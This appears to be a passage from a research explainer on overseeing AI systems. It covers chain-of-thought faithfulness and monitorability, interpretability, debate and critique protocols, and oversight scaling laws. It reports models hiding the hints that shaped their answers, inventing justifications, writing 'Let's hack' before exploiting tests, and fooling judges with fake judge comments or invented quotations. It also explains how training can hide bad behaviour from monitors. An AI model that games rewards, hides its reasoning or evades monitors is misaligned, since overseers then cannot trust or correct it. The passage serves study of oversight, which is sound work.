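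Eigner and colleagues have tried only the software checks, on two mathematical claims. One was that the largest value of x × e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings and left the choice to a person. They did not run the audit on this example. They also say their method does not cover claims that need testing against data, so it would not have settled the A-Lab dispute.

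Medvedev and colleagues ask a person to approve every assumption that an AI system adds, and use Lean to check everything that follows from those assumptions. They tried the procedure on four small problems, with one agent based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and another on GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to predict the next ball drawn from a box, estimate the number of fish in a simulated lake, choose when to add salt to heating water, and work out how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. Both agents solved all four problems. Their proofs ran to as many as 428 lines, but the reviewer never had to read more than 97 lines of assumptions and conclusions, and usually read about 30.

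The trial shows that the procedure can work on simple problems whose answers the researchers could judge, but not how often a reviewer would approve a false assumption. The reviewer also has to be able to read Lean. A real study might need hundreds of assumptions, which would create more opportunities for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt. Approving an assumption also doesn't test whether it is true. A chemist might agree that the 40 battery cells had identical electrodes when they did not, and would need the factory's batch records or a new set of cells to discover the error.

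## Do a system's explanations show how it reached its answer?

The bus company's agent wrote its page of explanation after finishing the battery recipe, so even if the page is right about the chemistry, it may not show why the agent chose the additive. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, the text they write while working towards an answer. Both texts and the choice of additive come from the computation inside the network, which takes billions of multiplications for each word. Either text may describe that computation inaccurately.

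A faithful explanation reports what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters little for a machine-checked proof, which holds no matter how the system found it. It matters more for a recipe or a medical diagnosis, because people can test these only in part and the real reason suggests what else they should test. Researchers often assume that chains of thought are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

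### The hint experiment

Researchers cannot simply read the cause of an answer from the network, so they plant one and check whether the model mentions it. They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. They set aside the cases where the model does not switch to C, and in the rest they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. A model that switches on 200 questions and mentions the hint on 50 of them has a faithfulness rate of 25%.

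That was the average rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The rate for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 39%. The study used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer key in the question's formatting, and a claim that the model had given the same answer before. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), and mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

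Young repeated the basic experiment on twelve open-weight models. Five of the six hints added text to the question, and these made the models switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied different criteria.

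The choice of judge makes a large difference. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which assessed whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A second method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain keywords and passed the rest to three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
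| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the formatting | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model can mention the professor and then ignore him, which may explain part of the gap in the second row. The two methods disagree on which hint the models acknowledged least, and Young did not check either method against human labels. The experiment is strong evidence that models leave out things that influenced them, but weak evidence of how often.

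The final answers disclosed even less than the chains of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its answers, so a person who read only that model's answers would have had no sign that a hint was involved.

Similar problems appear without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are reversed, at least one answer is wrong. If it also justifies the two answers with different kinds of evidence, it may have settled on "yes" first and found reasons afterwards.

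### Leaving out a reason or giving a false one

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms may not mention the colleague's remark that made her look for them, but the symptoms could still be part of her real reasoning.

Other experiments test whether the written reasoning contributes to the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four methods: asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes, rewording the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68 to get 408. Researchers then insert a mistake by changing the 68 to 78, and let the model continue. If it answers 418, it was using the written numbers. If it still answers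 408, it either calculated the answer elsewhere or corrected the mistake without mentioning it.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler test to chains of thought that had failed to mention a hint. In many settings, replacing the chain with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting it changed 60%, so those chains had affected the answer even though they left out the hint. The researchers also generated many chains for each question. When the hint came from a professor, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two other small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting.

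The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone overseeing a working system usually has only the chain that came with the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the explanation false, but it could leave the bus company's engineers without the fact they need.

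### Why hard tasks may require written reasoning

An incomplete chain of thought can still help people notice trouble. Its monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect what the system is doing. A chain that omits a professor's hint scores badly for faithfulness, but a reader who sees in it a plan to delete the company's backups can still stop the agent.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect such plans to appear. Nearly all leading AI systems are transformers, networks that pass each word, or part of a word, through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can return to the bottom only when the model writes something and reads it back. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, takes ten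 passes through the stack, and the model must write something down after each of the first nine. For tasks that are hard enough, the chain of thought is therefore part of the model's working memory.

This doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes, although models trained on human language tend to use words in the usual way. The model might also write out only the harmless part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, add that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Deleting a database, for example, can take one command. Models often write out their reasoning even on easy tasks, but later models may lose this tendency.

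Experiments support the distinction between easy and hard tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into chains of thought, finds that a task's difficulty affects how much the chain influences the answer. In 2026, Dhoot compared simple and complex hints, using 11 models from six families and 60 questions that each model could usually answer. A simple hint named the wrong option, while a complex one might give it as the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, with 0 standing for A, 1 for B and so on. The remainder is 2, so the hint points to C.

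When given a simple hint, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot cautions that models may have ignored complex hints because they couldn't solve them, rather than because they were unwilling to use them silently. Models also differ in which calculations they can do without writing anything down. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could multiply large numbers this way. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurements for each new model.

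METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) suggesting that chains of thought may contain enough information for monitoring. It recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad for memory and planning instead of a full account of the model's reasoning. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* makes the compatible argument that a hint can bias a series of small choices while every written step remains plausible. On this account, such bias might cause some harmful behaviour but would not be enough for complicated scheming.

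Models' chains of thought have already revealed things that their actions alone would not have. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In a November 2026 study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, as Exame reports. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Developers who read such suspicions have reason to doubt that the models will behave the same way outside the test.

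But extra text can also mislead the reader. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the reviewer did worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research with a similar finding. Exame also mentions tests in which the chain of thought exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. A company could run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and investigate any record that either run flags. It would still catch every violation that the monitor flags from the actions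 alone, but it would have more false alarms to investigate.

### How training can spoil the chain of thought

Training a model not to mention bad behaviour in its chain of thought can hide the behaviour without stopping it. Suppose the coding model that stores three correct answers instead of calculating the tax earns 1 point whenever its program passes the tests. The developer subtracts half a point if its chain of thought mentions the shortcut. A program that calculates the tax passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 points on average. The shortcut always passes, so it earns 0.5 points if the model mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. Training therefore favours using the shortcut without mentioning it, and the developer can no longer spot it by reading the chain of thought.

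Korbak and colleagues describe less direct pressures with the same effect. The same parameters usually produce both the chain of thought and the final answer, so training the answer to look good may change the chain too. People who see the chain while rating answers may prefer models whose reasoning looks tidy. Publishing the chains would let users report problems, but it would also give companies a reason to make the text look safe. Korbak and colleagues don't reject all such training, because it might also make the reasoning itself safer. They want developers to measure its effect on monitorability and consider the result before releasing a model.

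A change to the network can weaken monitorability without any such pressure. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. If the 100-layer network ran through its layers four times for each word, it could perform 400 consecutive steps before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra had alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the method until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

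In March 2026, OpenAI and university researchers reported that models have little control over what they write in their chains of thought. They gave models instructions about the chain itself, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this as a safeguard, because a model that cannot control its chain of thought will have difficulty making it misleading.

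That safeguard has since weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue as OpenAI builds more intelligent systems. They measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well models control one, which they call imperfect proxies for monitorability. Better initial training and some changes to the network improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could improve control, as could training on text from other models. The March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning sharply reduced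 control, so the effect probably depends on how developers use it.

### Comparing an explanation with the computation

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the network, which lets them test an explanation instead of judging whether it sounds right. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this for simple addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced which internal features led to the answer. One group of features estimated the sum roughly, putting it in the low nineties. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results together gave 95.

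When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the features show that the model used a different one. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations and had separately been trained to produce the right number, which would account for the mismatch without any intention to deceive.

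The same study found a case in which the model's chain of thought worked backwards from the user's answer. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The correct answer is 3. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, which looks like an ordinary calculation. Inside the network, the suggested 4 had helped to produce the 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. A hint experiment could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer, but tracing the network's features also showed how the change happened.

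This kind of tracing is slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human effort, and an agent's chain of thought may run to thousands of words. The researchers also trace a simplified replacement for parts of the network, so they must check their account by changing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as expected.

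A newer method identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the J-lens averages such effects over many contexts to link patterns inside the network with the words they tend to produce later. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these patterns the J-space. If a chain of thought discussed only chemistry while the lens showed "professor" among the active concepts, a reader would have reason to suspect that the hint affected the answer.

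The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which a small part of its activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a model's computation outside the J-space to the automatic processes that keep a person upright. The lens's main limitation as a check on explanations is that it covers only what a model could readily express. Most of the computation happens outside the J-space, and a cause of the answer may lie there. The lens also averages over many contexts, which could hide an effect that occurs in only one.

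Dehaene and Naccache (2026) give an outside view from neuroscience in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They discussed the work with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising it, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a detailed review than to an independent replication. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents. The J-lens is progress towards such tools, but finding a concept inside a model does not prove that the concept caused a particular answer.

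### Training models to write solutions people can check

If people only need to check an answer, a clear argument for it may be more useful than an accurate account of how the model found it. Anyone can use the school method to confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, even though Claude did not calculate the sum that way.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write such arguments in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a weaker model, the verifier, learned to judge whether its solutions were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in others for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The incorrect solutions then became training examples for the verifier. Over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool,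 and people with limited time also became better at judging the prover's solutions. Training only for correct answers had the opposite effect, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging the resulting solutions.

The more readable prover was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The loss can be worth accepting when someone checks the solutions. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 problems right, but a reader catches only 2 of its 10 errors because its solutions are hard to follow. Another gets 85 right, and the reader catches 10 of its 15 errors. The first model leaves 8 undetected errors and the second leaves 5. The first is still better for someone who never checks the solutions, because it makes fewer errors overall.

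Kirchner and colleagues could reward correct solutions because they already knew the answers. Nobody knows the answers to the problems people most need help with, so developers would have to hope that a system trained to write clearly about school mathematics would also write clearly about those problems.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea of readability to chains of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they use a language model to score each chain for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. But a chain that omitted the professor's hint could still get full marks for coverage if it contained a complete argument for the same answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend using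 the scores to track a model's normal behaviour, alongside separate tests of models that try to avoid detection.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a way to improve chains of thought without training a model to satisfy a monitor. They reward chains that carry information about the model's output. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

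where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain C. If two outputs are equally likely, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A chain that settles the matter provides one bit, while a chain that fits both outputs equally well provides none.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed them. All three became easier to monitor. In models with undamaged chains, the training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But a chain can have high mutual information with the output without being faithful. A chain that ends with "so the answer is C" predicts the output perfectly whether or not it mentions the professor.

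## Can other AI systems help people judge work beyond their own ability?

The bus company's chemists cannot judge every step behind the agent's battery recipe, but they could show it to a second AI system and ask what is wrong with it. This is a simple form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people judge work they could not judge alone, usually with help from AI. But the second system may also be mistaken, or may mislead them.

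In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested one of the simplest forms of this help, in which people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while working on difficult questions. The participants did substantially better than they did unaided, and better than the assistant did alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

### Asking an AI system to find the faults

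An AI system's critique lists possible faults in a piece of work. If one of them is that the additive breaks down below −10 °C, the chemists can test this by cooling a cell.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. The critics also invented flaws, which took time to check. If a critic reports 40 faults, only 10 are real, and each takes half a day to check, the chemists spend 15 days on imaginary ones. A critic that reports no faults may also have missed some. The 2022 research found that larger models write work that is harder to criticise but are also better critics. It isn't obvious which effect will matter more as systems improve.

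### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Developers often train a model on examples that people have labelled as good or bad. If the model is more capable than the people, some of the labels will be wrong. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces to Burns and colleagues, asks whether the model can still end up better than its supervisors. Researchers can test this today with a small model in the supervisor's place. They measure the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

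(trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large model would reach 90% if it learned from the true answers. If the large model reaches 78% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60% of the gap.

A strong model can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes are random. The model cannot predict random mistakes, so the easiest pattern to learn is usually the correct one. But if the supervisor always approves confidently worded recipes, the model can learn that pattern and repeat the mistake. Human mistakes are often systematic in this way. The method also gives the chemists no way to check a particular recipe, because it only produces a model that they hope is better.

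### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's errors. After training, people can use the answers without holding a debate each time.

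In one example, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each place's merits, only the line of argument that the two systems consider decisive. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

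Irving and colleagues support this with an argument from complexity theory. A judge who hears from only one system can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. If two systems debate as well as possible over many turns, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every question a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

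Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge has no time to count. Alice must split her claim, so she says 95 of the primes are no greater than 500 and the other 74 are above it. The judge can confirm that these add up to 169. Her opponent, Bob, knows the first figure is right, so he disputes the second, and Alice has to split the upper range in turn. After at most ten splits they are arguing about a single number, say 899, which Alice counts as prime. The judge finds that 899 is 29 × 31, and Bob wins. For a billion numbers, about thirty splits would be enough. A perfect opponent could expose any false total this way, so Alice does best to give the true one at the start.

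Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. In their own, much more modest experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the limited computing power of real systems. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Both systems can learn from a fast test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factorise the number to know which. He can only guess which claim to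 challenge, and the debate will almost certainly end on a small claim of Alice's that is true. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, even against a far more powerful opponent. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, that means documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

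*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that avoids this because Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how wrong the estimate is. They repeat the process on the claim she picked, and at the last level human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

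Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice disputes is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, it is off by about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

The protocol works only if Alice can answer every smaller claim in her honest arguments and those arguments are stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 5% chance of error in each study creates at most a 20% chance of overturning the claim. A proof with 100 essential steps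 has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could, in the worst case, make it certain that the proof contains an error.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This protects people from false arguments but could also exclude many true ones, especially long chains of reasoning. The guaranteed reward for an honest argument also shrinks, to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for d levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 in a game whose final round is worth at most 1, so a developer might struggle to detect it among the random variations of training. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten.

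The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Nobody has yet shown that people can break the questions they care about into stable arguments.

### Debates with a hidden text

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not see. Hiding the passage imitated the gap in knowledge between an expert and a layperson, and it stopped the judge from looking up the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the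 advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the gain must have come from debaters bringing out evidence that the judge lacked. A chemist who can read the whole recipe and still not understand it has a different problem.

Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, tested debates without hidden information. They did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly.

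Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these studies did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. That rule makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant chose its own answer.

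### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. The judge saw the whole problem, and one model chose and defended its own solution. In the debates, a second copy of that model also wrote whether it agreed and why. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They scored each judge by averaging how well it identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

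| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

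Where debate helped, the judge improved mostly by approving fewer wrong solutions. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also checked the work much less often once a critic had commented, and summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a company could measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge still checks the work. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, which also costs less to run than a longer debate.

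### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate in a study with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants in the debate group picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

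The rise is statistically significant, but the percentages correspond to only 53 correct answers from 92 people after the debate. That is too few to show that they did better than guessing between two statements, which would give 50%. The best result came from combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges responded less predictably in the same study. When the researchers gave the judges no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

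A debater can also win people over without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used padding, jargon, logical fallacies or the influence of first impressions. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects deliberate use of these techniques rather than their effect in an ordinary debate. But training a system to win debates would encourage it to find such techniques.

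### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of using debate during training. They trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's approval was the main reward, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if they came from the judge. About 30% of the way through training, it did this around 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

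Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without the true answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. A chance to reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. In a similar study by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and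 colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They leave open whether the benefits extend to questions without a definite answer.

A company would need more than good training results before it trusted such a system. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it with false results. To rely on debate, the company would have to show four things:

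- The agent has become good at debating.
- Doing well in debates means that it is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is relevant mainly to the first two conditions, and only for mathematics. The fourth is hard to meet where one false result could do great damage.

### How oversight changes as the capability gap grows

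Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how much stronger a system can be before a weaker one fails to oversee it. They treated oversight as a contest and used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one contest in eleven, or about 9%.

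A model that is good in general may be poor at oversight, so the researchers gave each model separate ratings. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. It also had a rating as overseer and another as opponent in each of four games. The researchers assumed that skill in a role stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. They estimated the chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability:

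| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses would succeed 50% of the time, so 51.7% is close to no oversight at all.

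These estimates already account for people working in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer is 400 points better at its role than an equally capable opponent is at evading it, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill at either role. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With two evenly spaced intermediate models, each stage succeeds 82% of the time, but the whole process succeeds only 56% of the time because all three stages must succeed.

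The games also differed in which side gained more from extra ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because more of the attackers' backdoors worked, not because they were better hidden. Oversight may therefore work better if people can choose tasks that favour the overseer.

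The percentages are rough. The researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to, and a pretend escape in a game is different from a real one. The estimates also assume that the straight-line trends continue and that each stage succeeds or fails independently. If every model in the chain has the same blind spot, the intermediate models add little protection.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

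Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI systems share blind spots, which would make them poor checks on one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested for shared errors in forecasting by comparing GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. On a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (a perfect match), the correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

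If two checkers each missed 10% of faults and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, the average of those three figures, both would miss about 8% of all faults (0.1² + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9). With a correlation of 0.2, both would miss under 3%. The 0.77 comes from forecasting, which is a different task from finding faults, so the 8% is only an illustration. But it suggests that a second AI opinion can be worth much less than it appears.

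More capable models may be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that models don't count as similar just because both are accurate. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this pattern holds, AI checkers would become less independent as people came to depend on them more.

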